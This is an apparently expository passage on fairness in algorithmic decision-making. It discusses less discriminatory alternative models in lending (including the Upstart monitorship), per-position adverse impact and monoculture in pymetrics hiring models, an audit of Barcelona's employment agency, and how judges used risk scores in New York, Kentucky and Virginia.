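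Even in the larger dataset, the search often missed the model that turned out to be the least discriminatory. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, it selected that model from the 100 in only 30 to 37 percent of runs. Laufer and his colleagues therefore warn against punishing a firm just because it considered and rejected a model that later proved fairer.

A plaintiff who builds an alternative after the fact has even more opportunity to benefit from luck. Many models perform similarly during development, and the plaintiff can use later records to choose one that happened to do better. To show that measured results aren't enough to identify a less discriminatory alternative, Laufer and colleagues describe an absurd rule that approves everyone in the lender's old records who repaid and every recent applicant. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no disparity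 on the new ones, but no lender could use it. They propose that a less discriminatory alternative must be reasonably expected to be at least as accurate in future, with a significantly smaller disparity. A court would have to judge, for example, whether a complicated neural network that outperforms the lender's simple model on past data would continue to do so.

Different default rates between groups are seldom a good defence for a lender who claims that no less discriminatory alternative exists. In the first example, a lender with perfect predictions would approve 70 people in group A and 80 in group B. It could equalise the approval rates by rejecting ten good borrowers in group B. Laufer and his colleagues score a model by the share of good borrowers it approves minus the share of bad borrowers it approves, with the second share weighted according to the cost of a default. With a weight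 of 1, perfect predictions score 1, the equalised version scores 140/150, or 0.93, and Model 1 scores 125/150 − 15/50, or 0.53. In theory, any model that scores 0.93 or less has an alternative that is at least as useful and has no disparity.

A lender may not be able to find that alternative from the information in a loan application. Laufer and his colleagues proved that finding the least discriminatory rule is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. They also showed that a firm with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a rule very close to it. For linear models, which add up weighted inputs as many traditional credit scores do, Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun developed a method in 2024 that searches for alternatives while limiting both false positives and false negatives. The method works on a fixed dataset, so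 its results may not hold for new applicants either.

### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public account of a search for a less discriminatory alternative to a real lending model concerns Upstart, whose software approves and prices consumer loans for partner banks. Its model uses applicants' education as well as their credit records. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants who had attended minority-serving colleges paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. The advocacy group, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (a civil rights organisation) and Democratic senators then wrote to the company.

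In December 2020, Upstart and the two organisations agreed that Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, would monitor the model and publish its findings. All three hoped that public tests of a real model would inform the wider debate. Upstart also had to research less discriminatory alternatives under a letter it had just received from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator.

Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by their graduates' earnings. It adjusted the earnings figures so that colleges where at least 80 percent of students belonged to one minority group had the same average as other colleges. The monitor did not measure the effect of these changes.

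In the second of its four reports titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*, published in 2021, Relman Colfax explains how it measured disparities. It estimated applicants' race from their surnames and addresses, and counted someone with a 50 percent chance of being Black as half a Black applicant. It did not adjust for credit history, because doing so would have meant assuming that the existing credit criteria had no less discriminatory substitutes.

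An impact ratio below 0.9 triggered a search for alternative models. This threshold is stricter than the four-fifths rule's 0.8, but the monitor considered it reasonable because a lender can change and retest an automated model fairly easily. Only the ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.9, in both early 2021 and early 2022, but the exact ratios are confidential. The monitor found no single input that seemed to act as a close proxy for race, though it could not rule out that a combination of inputs did.

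For Relman Colfax's third report (2022), the monitor trained models with many combinations of inputs and settings. Upstart measured accuracy with an error score that covered both default and early repayment, and a lower score was better. The current model's average score depended on which records served as the test, with a standard error of 10 points. Relman Colfax therefore presumed that an alternative up to 10 points worse would serve Upstart's business as well as the current model. It focused on two candidates:

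| Compared with the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, at 0.9 or above |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so its revenue would have risen with either model, while the banks and investors would have borne any losses. The profit estimates assume the current model's predictions are correct, although the monitor found the model predicted too many defaults. Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was complete. The monitor asked Upstart to apply the same method to later versions.

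Upstart rejected the tolerance. It tests two models on the same sets of records and looks at the difference between their scores, which is the better way to tell which is more accurate. Suppose the current model scores 90, 100 and 110 on three sets of records, and an alternative scores 95, 105 and 115, where a higher score means lower accuracy. Each model's scores vary by 20 points, but the alternative is 5 points worse on every set. The monitor's tolerance also depends on the amount of testing. Relman Colfax calculated that it would shrink to about 5 points with the larger number of test sets Upstart normally used, even though a given loss of accuracy would cost investors just as much.

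The monitor argued more convincingly that a small difference in testing may not matter once a model is in use. It trained a baseline model and a less discriminatory one on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the less discriminatory model was 8.9 points worse than the baseline. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and it did better in two of five subsets. But this was a single experiment, and the monitor had used some later records to decide which inputs to drop.

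The parties never resolved the disagreement. According to Relman Colfax's final report (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.9 threshold and a search whenever a model failed it. Upstart also offered its own alternative, which it said could substantially reduce approval disparities, but the monitor did not verify this. The monitor and the two organisations declined to endorse Upstart's proposal for a separate programme with lower interest rates for disadvantaged applicants, who would be identified by neighbourhood. The monitorship ended in March 2024 without a conclusion about whether Upstart had broken the law.

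### How much accuracy a lender should give up

Relman Colfax warned that a lender that accepts no measured loss in performance will rarely adopt an alternative, because it built its current model to do as well as possible on that measure. Elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing". Several lenders in the interviews by Black and colleagues did insist on no loss. One interviewee had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful.

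Another interviewee pointed out that lenders may let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5 percent before they retrain it, and asked why they could not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity. This retraining threshold seems a sounder basis for a tolerance than the monitor's margin of error, because the lender already considers that level of performance good enough for its business. It might not suit Upstart, which argued that its investors were unusually sensitive to accuracy.

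The law has never set a numerical threshold for when a lender must adopt a less discriminatory alternative. The test in the official commentary on Regulation B was whether an alternative could "reasonably" achieve the business need "as well". The federal housing department wrote in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", then in 2023 that some extra cost would not rule out an alternative. Lenders told Black and her colleagues that they searched for alternatives mainly to satisfy government examiners, not because they feared lawsuits. Pressure from examiners has weakened since the CFPB stopped examining lenders on statistical disparities alone and then, in 2026, removed disparate impact from Regulation B.

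### Whether the search itself uses race

A lender cannot look for a model with a smaller racial disparity without data on race. Many lenders fear that using this data to choose a model is disparate treatment. In the first example, Model 2 approves ten fewer people in group B than Model 1 does. Some people in group B whom Model 1 would have approved could complain that they were denied a loan because the lender wanted to approve more people in group A.

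The usual reply is that the lender uses race to compare models, not applicants, and that the chosen model is still blind to race. In its second report, Relman Colfax calls such models "protected-class neutral". Nobody is entitled to Model 1, since it was one of several equally accurate options and the lender had not yet used it on anyone. In *Ricci*, by contrast, New Haven threw out the results of an exam that firefighters had already taken. The Supreme Court said in that case that an employer may consider in advance how to design a test that gives people of every race a fair opportunity.

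This reply is most convincing when the lender picks among finished models, and less convincing when data on race influence training. In adversarial debiasing, for example, a second model tests the main model's predictions for disparities and provides feedback to reduce them. Black and her colleagues disagree with the lenders' view that protected data must play no part in developing a model, but they do not argue the legal point in detail.

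Many lenders keep data on race away from the people who build their models. One engineer said the compliance team would tell developers to change a model but not let them see the analysis, so they did not know what to fix. Another lender gives developers an automatic disparity check but limits how often they can run it, in case repeated runs indirectly reveal applicants' race. At a third, the lawyers approved a broad search for less discriminatory models in which developers used demographic data only to evaluate each model after training it.

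## Hiring tools that pass a fairness test overall and fail it job by job

A lender looking for a less discriminatory model can test every candidate on the same pool of loan applicants. A hiring vendor may run hundreds of models for different jobs and employers, so its auditors have to choose between testing the results together and testing each job separately. The choice can reverse the verdict, as in this invented example of a vendor with two jobs to fill:

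| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Job 2 | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 0.91 |

The pooled results easily pass the four-fifths rule, but job 1 fails it for Black applicants and job 2 fails it for white applicants. Both gaps are statistically significant (z = 4.3 and 2.9). The high pass rate at job 2 does not help a Black applicant who wants job 1, especially if the two jobs are at different companies.

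Pooling results across jobs can also create a racial gap that doesn't exist within any single job. This can happen if Black applicants apply more often for the job that rejects more people, as in the earlier example of a strict and a lenient mortgage lender.

The federal guidelines on employee selection apply the fairness test to each job, but New York City's bias audit rules let a vendor pool data from several employers. For years, the published evidence on pymetrics, a prominent vendor, was reassuring, but it came from the company's own tests and from combined results.

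### How pymetrics built and tested its models

Applicants to pymetrics' clients played 12 or 16 short online games that had no winners or losers. The company used the games to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each role, the employer chose at least 50 current employees, usually its high performers, to play the same games. The company then trained a model to distinguish how these employees played from how other people in its database played, and the model recommended applicants who played like the employees.

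Pymetrics took fairness seriously by the standards of its industry. According to *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019), the company designed its games so that scores would not correlate with protected characteristics. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) said it would "proactively debias each of our algorithms" and check them frequently once they were in use.

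In the summer of 2020, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined how pymetrics debiased its models (*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*). The company's data scientists searched for the combination of game features that best identified the client's employees with the least disparity. They tested each model on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had given their sex and race, with equal numbers from each demographic group. A model needed an impact ratio of at least 0.8 whether it recommended the top 50 percent or the top 30 percent of players. If no model passed, the company deployed none.

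The auditors read the source code and confirmed that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They also fed in manipulated employee data, as a malicious client might, but could not get a biased model past the test. Before each model was released, a second data scientist at pymetrics had to review it, along with a checklist of more than 100 questions. Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

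The company paid for the audit through a grant to the auditors' university, and four of its employees co-authored the published account. The auditors took sensible precautions, such as collecting the money before they delivered their findings and keeping their tests secret from the company. The audit's limited scope was a bigger problem, because the auditors had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule as the measure and did not check how deployed models treated real applicants.

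A model can pass a fairness test on a reference group and fail it on the people who apply for a particular job. Suppose a model recommends 70 percent of cautious players and 30 percent of bold ones. If half of the Black players and half of the white players in the reference group are cautious, it recommends 50 percent of each. But if 30 percent of the Black applicants and 80 percent of the white applicants for a job are cautious, it recommends 42 and 62 percent, an impact ratio of 0.68. Wilson and colleagues recognised that the reference group might not resemble real applicants. They were partly reassured by pymetrics' policy of retesting deployed models and replacing any that failed, but the audit did not cover that policy.

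Researchers at pymetrics had separately analysed the recommendations of deployed models and found no difference between groups that would prompt scrutiny under US law, but they reported results combined across jobs. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) still used the 2020 audit as an example of a company that had kept its commitment to fairness.

### Testing each position separately

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence. Pymetrics gave the researchers records of about 4.2 million applications, which 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under their agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential information from the paper but could not edit or veto the findings.

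The models recommended 58 percent of applicants on average. Bommasani and colleagues treat the other 42 percent as rejected, because a position drew about 2,400 applications on average and recruiters could not read them all. They do not know whom the employers hired.

Overall, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The pooled results therefore passed, as the company's researchers had reported. Bommasani and colleagues compared each group with the group recommended at the highest rate for each position. They counted adverse impact only where the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

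| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended overall | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Adverse impact before correction | 17.6% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| Adverse impact after correction | 10.6% | 5.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The correction deals with false alarms. A test at the 5 percent level wrongly flags about one fair comparison in 20, so 772 perfectly fair positions would still produce about 39 significant gaps. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which starts from each position's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. The analyst ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one ranked i with a limit of

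(i ÷ m) × 0.05

The analyst finds the last p-value in the ranking that is within its limit, and counts that result and every one ranked before it as significant. With five positions, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30, the first four would be significant without the correction, but only the first three are significant with it.

The correction aims to keep false alarms below 5 percent of the accepted results. For Black applicants, it cut the number of positions flagged for adverse impact from 136 to 82, of which perhaps four would be false alarms. The stricter count is right for describing the vendor as a whole, but the researchers point out that an agency investigating one employer might reasonably look at the uncorrected result for that employer's job.

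The 82 positions made up a tenth of those tested but received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. This may be partly because a gap of a given size is easier to detect at a position with many applicants.

Grouping jobs by occupation again hid most of the problem. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, but one position in six showed adverse impact after the correction. Only architecture and engineering also failed as a group, with a ratio of 0.65, and it had just eight testable positions.

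Very few positions showed adverse impact against women as a whole, but 44 percent of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. The test for Black women compares eight combinations of race and sex instead of four racial groups. With more groups, the highest recommendation rate tends to be higher, so the other groups are more likely to fall short of it.

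### What the disparity means for applicants

Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune report, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*, correctly describes the 25.9 percent as a share of applications, but its full headline refers to "over 25% of Black applicants tainted by bias". The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one affected position was higher, at 31 percent, but many of them still got a recommendation.

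The number of missing recommendations is a better guide to the harm. If Black applicants to the affected positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most recommended group, another 11,513 of their applications would have received recommendations. That is 29 percent of the applications they sent to those positions and 7 percent of all their applications. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320, or 4 percent of all their applications.

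Only 40 percent of applicants in the data had reported their race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. The researchers did not guess the race of the others, and they tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported it. They expect their counts to be too low because some affected applicants and entire positions were left out. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low. People who report their race may play the assessment games differently from those who do not, and the untested positions may be better or worse than the tested ones.

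The figures also do not count legal violations. Many applicants were outside the United States, and London was the most common city, so American employment law would not cover all these positions. Where it does, an employer could still argue that the games predict good work. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on job performance and could not tell whether pymetrics might have built a less discriminatory model at similar cost.

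Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the company's promise, which concerned the four-fifths rule, not legal liability. It is unclear whether the company missed these gaps when it checked its deployed models or found them only after thousands of people had applied. A vendor with such records could run the position-by-position test itself in an afternoon.

### Rejection by every employer

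Bommasani and colleagues also studied what happens to people who apply to several employers that use the same vendor. They call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. In the extreme case, the employers share a model. The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one company. Someone who applied to two companies with the same model would get the same score from both, but this affected very few applicants.

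The game data was a more common link. An applicant played the games once, and pymetrics reused the results for any other application within 330 days. If someone was tired or distracted that day, every model that assessed them would use the same poor data, whereas with separate interviews a bad day would affect only one application.

To measure the effect, the researchers compared actual outcomes with what would happen if each position made an independent decision. If the positions recommend shares s₁ to sₖ of their applicants, an applicant's chance of no recommendation from any of them is

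(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

If two positions each have a 40 percent rejection rate and the decisions are independent, 16 percent of the people who apply to both would be rejected from both. If the same model made both decisions, the same 40 percent would be rejected from both.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 percent were recommended for none. If rejections were independent and every position had the average rejection rate of 42 percent, about 3 percent would be rejected from all four. Of those who applied to ten, 4 percent were recommended for none, compared with well under 0.1 percent by the same rough calculation. The paper's own baseline is more exact because it uses the rejection rate of each position people applied to. Actual rates of total rejection were higher than that baseline for every number of applications.

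The 4 percent figure, which has drawn attention, describes very few people. Only 522 applicants applied to exactly ten positions, so about 21 of them were rejected by all ten. More than four fifths of applicants applied only once. The evidence that outcomes were correlated is much stronger, since it comes from more than half a million people with at least two applications.

It is less clear that the shared vendor caused the correlation. Some people are better suited than others to the jobs they apply for, and independent employers would notice this too. Suppose half of applicants have a 70 percent chance of rejection at any employer and the other half have a 14 percent chance. The average rejection rate is 42 percent, and two employers deciding independently about each person would both reject 25 percent of applicants. The baseline would be only 18 percent, because it is calculated as if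 everyone were equally likely to be rejected.

Bommasani and colleagues tried to address this by applying their method to hiring without a common vendor. They used an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. Bommasani and colleagues grouped applications with the same name and other key characteristics as if they came from one person. In this data, the baseline predicted that 57.7 percent of fictitious applicants with two applications would get no callback, and the actual figure was 58.2 percent. Across all numbers of applications, the differences were no larger than chance would produce.

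Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess rejections may therefore be specific to screening by a single vendor. Two differences between the studies weaken this comparison. Kline and his co-authors designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, so employers had few strong or weak candidates to agree about. Real applicants differ much more, so their results might be correlated across employers even if every employer used its own test. The experiment also covered only entry-level jobs, whereas pymetrics screened for jobs up to director.

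A simulation gives a better idea of whether rejected applicants had other options. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models and obtained usable results for 939 people. Each of them was recommended by at least 52 models. Because nobody applies for 495 kinds of job, the researchers then looked only at the models that might plausibly have assessed each person, meaning those that had assessed at least one other applicant to the same jobs. There were 145 of these on average. An applicant would have needed to be assessed by 25 of them, chosen at random, to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 percent, whereas ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

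Rates of repeated rejection may not differ by race, so a test of group disparities can miss the problem completely. Someone who keeps failing because they play the games in an unusual way may have no claim under discrimination law, even if the games have nothing to do with the work.

### An audit of a public employment agency

Testing each job separately still leaves out what happens before and after a model makes its recommendation. Barcelona's city council runs an employment service, Barcelona Activa, whose staff use a commercial search platform called TalentClue to find candidates for employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) analysed about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from September 2017 to September 2022. She divided the process into seven stages:

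1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to one of its analysts.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns matching profiles.
6. The analyst picks a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides.

Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An auditor who looked only at these totals would have found nothing wrong. The totals are incomplete, because the agency does not systematically record what happens after it sends a shortlist to an employer.

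At the shortlisting stage, the results depended on the type of job:

| | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men for low-paid and part-time jobs but worse for the others. The gap was also large among candidates aged 46 to 55, where 10.4 percent of women and 13.3 percent of men were shortlisted. The two ratios below 0.8 in the table would count as adverse impact under the American rule of thumb, but European and Spanish law have no such threshold, and 0.786 is so close to 0.8 that the difference should carry little weight.

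Women were also matched with vacancies whose minimum salary was on average €1,147 lower than that of vacancies matched with men. The gap appeared within 15 of 20 sectors and was statistically significant in 12, so women and men working in different sectors does not fully explain it.

Galdón-Clavell had no data on qualifications, skills or work experience, so the women and men she compared may not have been equally qualified for the vacancies. She argues that preferences cannot explain the full-time gap because analysts, not candidates, choose the matches. That rules out the simple explanation that women did not apply, but differences in experience could still contribute, and she accepts elsewhere that she cannot separate the effects of the candidates, the platform and the analysts. The significance tests may also overstate the certainty of the results, because one candidate can appear in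 many pairings and those pairings are not independent.

Pooling five years of data hides changes over time. The overall gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, while the shortlisting rate for everyone fell from about 18 to 9 percent. Halving the rate for both sexes would have reduced the gap only to a little over 3 points, so women's relative position did improve. The five-year ratios may therefore make the agency look worse than it was by the end. They also don't reflect 2017 well, when the gap was wide enough for an auditor to see without splitting the data by job.

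Some groups barely appeared in the data. People over 55 made up 15.6 percent of the city's workforce, but the records contained none. The agency might have failed to reach them, or someone might have removed their records when preparing the dataset. Comparing shortlisting rates would not have revealed their absence, because a rate can't be calculated for a group with no candidates.

Barcelona Activa does not have the information needed to find the cause of any of these gaps. TalentClue's owner kept the platform's matching and ranking methods, and the results of any fairness tests, secret from the agency and the auditor. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of which filters or keywords they used. An analyst could have excluded every woman from a search, which would be direct discrimination, and the auditor could not have detected it.

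Galdón-Clavell concludes that organisations need continuous monitoring with support from independent evaluators. The European Union funded the work, but she works for Eticas, a company that carries out such audits and has a commercial interest in that recommendation. Her more modest proposals are easier to accept. She says agencies should record the search terms their analysts use, and insist on access to a vendor's documentation and test results before buying its software.

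## How judges and recruiters use the scores

Most judges and recruiters, like Barcelona's analysts, make the final decision themselves. They see a score or a recommendation and may follow it for some people but not for others. A vendor's fairness figures cover only the tool's recommendations, so they do not include any disparity that judges and recruiters add or remove afterwards.

Suppose a tool recommends release for 80 of 100 defendants in each of two groups, so the impact ratio of its recommendations is 1. If judges accept 90 percent of those recommendations for one group and 60 percent for the other, and release nobody else, they release 72 people from the first group and 48 from the second. The impact ratio of the actual releases is 0.67, although the tool recommended release at the same rate for both groups.

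### The case for algorithms: bail in New York City

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and three colleagues made the best-known case for letting algorithms guide judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained a model on New York City bail cases and simulated what would happen if it made the decisions. The model could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. It could also reduce racial disparities in who was jailed at the same time. "Crime" in these figures mainly means missing a court date, the risk judges had to consider under New York law.

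The outcomes of jailed defendants are missing, which is an example of the selective labels problem. Kleinberg and his colleagues partly avoided it by comparing strict and lenient judges who handled similar cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100. The model picks ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, all of whose outcomes are known. If fewer of the remaining 80 miss court than of the 80 the strict judge released, the model has chosen better than the strict judge did. The headline figures also covered people whom the model would release but judges had jailed. The researchers had to estimate their outcomes from those of similar people whom judges had released.

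Other research on New York City also suggests that its judges could make better decisions. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) estimated in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants came from judges treating people with the same risk of misconduct differently. According to Courthouse News, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of the city's judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. But a sophisticated machine learning model for the city also discriminated against Black defendants of equal risk, even though its training data left out race and ethnicity.

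The simulated gains also assume that judges follow the model's advice. Suppose judges jail 30 of every 100 defendants, and a model recommends releasing ten of those 30 and jailing ten riskier people instead. If judges follow only the advice to jail, they end up jailing 40. In interviews for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges in four large American criminal courts described this kind of selective use, invoking risk scores in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions.

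### Required risk scores in Kentucky

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. In the version that took effect in March 2011, a defendant got seven points for facing a new charge while another case was pending, two for earlier misdemeanour convictions and one for having no verified means of support. Scores of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges learned the risk level but not the exact score.

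In June 2011, a new law required judges to consider a defendant's risk level and recommended that they set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could still demand money if they gave a reason. *Who decides* (McKay, 2025) reports that 90 percent of cases in the preceding months were low or moderate risk, but judges had waived money bail in only 32 percent of them.

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined more than a million Kentucky cases and found that the state's risk assessment law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released. Missed court dates and new crimes before trial both rose. Judges also returned to their old habits over time, and more than half of the initial effect had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). It also reported that nobody oversaw how judges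 used the scores or penalised them for ignoring the scores. Kentucky did not get the large fall in jailing or the fall in crime that a simulation might have predicted.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separated the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it, and found that judges responded to the recommendation even though most already knew the risk levels. Only low- and moderate-risk defendants received the new recommendation, so high-risk defendants served as a comparison group. Relative to that group, decisions to set no money bail rose by about 50 percent. Some of this increase could have come from judges who began to look at risk levels only because the law required it, but Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80 percent of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself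 increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge from blame. In a simplified version of the argument, a judge sets no money bail when

p × m < d

Here p is the chance that the defendant misses court or commits a crime, m is how bad it would be for the judge to have released a defendant who does either, and d is how bad the judge considers detaining someone. If d is 1 and m is 5, the judge is lenient whenever p is below 20 percent. If the judge can point to an official recommendation and m falls to 4, the limit rises to 25 percent, even though the judge's estimate of the risk has not changed.

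### Different overrides for Black and white defendants

Defendants did not benefit equally from the new leniency. Albright analysed 383,080 initial bail decisions for male defendants from July 2009 to June 2013 in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, a set of slides for a 2019 conference. Judges were more likely to override the recommendation for Black defendants than for white ones, and differences in charges and criminal history explained little of the change.

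Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants with the same score received lenient bail at similar rates. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the recommendation then raised the lenient bail rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Black defendants had higher scores on average, so if judges had followed the recommendation in every case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so an audit of the tool alone would have found only about a third of it.

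A gap like this can arise in two ways. In an invented example, two states each have two judges and 200 low-risk defendants. In the first state, the judges differ from each other, but neither treats Black and white defendants differently. In the second state, both judges treat defendants differently by race.

| Released without money bail | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| First state: lenient judge | 56 of 80 = 70% | 14 of 20 = 70% |
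| First state: strict judge | 8 of 20 = 40% | 32 of 80 = 40% |
| First state: total | 64 of 100 | 46 of 100 |
| Second state: each judge | 32 of 50 = 64% | 23 of 50 = 46% |
| Second state: total | 64 of 100 | 46 of 100 |

The totals are identical, but the two states need different remedies. The first needs to get its strict judge to follow the lenient judge's policy. The second needs to address disparate treatment in both courtrooms.

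In Kentucky, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect mostly reflects differences between judges. Black defendants are concentrated in a few counties and make up less than 5 percent of defendants in more than half of the state's counties. Once the analysis allows each judge to respond differently to the law, the racial difference shrinks by 75 percent and is no longer statistically significant. Judges whose caseloads had 10 percentage points more Black defendants responded 4.1 points less. But rural counties in Kentucky are mostly white, and this relationship is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for whether a county is rural, so it doesn't prove that judges responded less because of race. Stevenson likewise found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for different regional trends.

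The 2019 slides also contain some evidence of the second pattern. Differences between judges explained most of the gap for low-risk defendants, but a gap remained for moderate-risk defendants when Albright compared decisions by the same judge in the same month. One possible reason is that "moderate" covers everything from 6 to 13 points. A judge who sees only that word may guess where in the range a defendant falls, and may guess higher for a Black defendant. If so, the simplified label encourages judges to consider race, which the tool left out. Albright called this evidence suggestive, and it is weaker than the evidence for differences between judges.

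### Sentencing in Virginia

When Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime in 1994, it aimed to free prison beds by diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders to probation or other lighter punishments. It introduced risk scores to help select them. From July 2002, courts across the state scored people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences on the chance of another felony conviction within three years, using age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. If a defendant scored below the cutoff, someone ticked the box "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the front of the judge's worksheet. State guidelines then treated both the usual sentence and the lighter one as compliant, so a judge could ignore the recommendation without explaining why.

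Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants who scored just below the cutoff, and so were recommended for a lighter punishment, with those who scored just above it. The two groups should be almost the same except for the recommendation, so a sharp difference in their sentences is good evidence that the recommendation caused it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Still, fewer than half of the people recommended for a lighter punishment received one.

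To find the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared changes in sentencing for eligible defendants with changes for people whose offences did not qualify for a score. Total incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, because courts gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. There was no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. Judges appeared to use the scores less over time, perhaps partly because the scores were of little use. Even under ideal conditions, the models tested in the study explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending.

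Judges also had aims that the tool did not share. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so youth raises a risk score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less culpable. Stevenson and Doleac estimated how the tool changed the treatment of young defendants relative to older ones, and simulated what would have happened if courts had followed every recommendation:

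| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | Actual use | Every recommendation followed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | +4 points | +15 points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

Judges' overrides prevented most of the increase. Someone who evaluated sentencing only by how accurately it predicts crime would count many of these overrides as errors. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that following the scores strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people.

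The working paper found no evidence that the tool widened racial disparities statewide, although the estimates could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Disparities grew, however, in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges in those courts also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In simulations where judges always followed the tool's recommendations, racial disparities increased slightly, but this result was not robust. Removing judges' discretion would therefore not clearly have solved the problem.

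Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a separate study of more than 50,000 Virginia drug, fraud and theft convictions, which also found signs of discrimination against Black offenders. The study found that low-risk offenders spent much less time in jail. This is consistent with Stevenson and Doleac's finding, because sentences for higher-risk people rose at the same time.

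In all these results, "judges" is shorthand for judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and the lawyers on both sides have access to the scores while they negotiate. Some apparent overrides may be plea deals that a judge merely approved.

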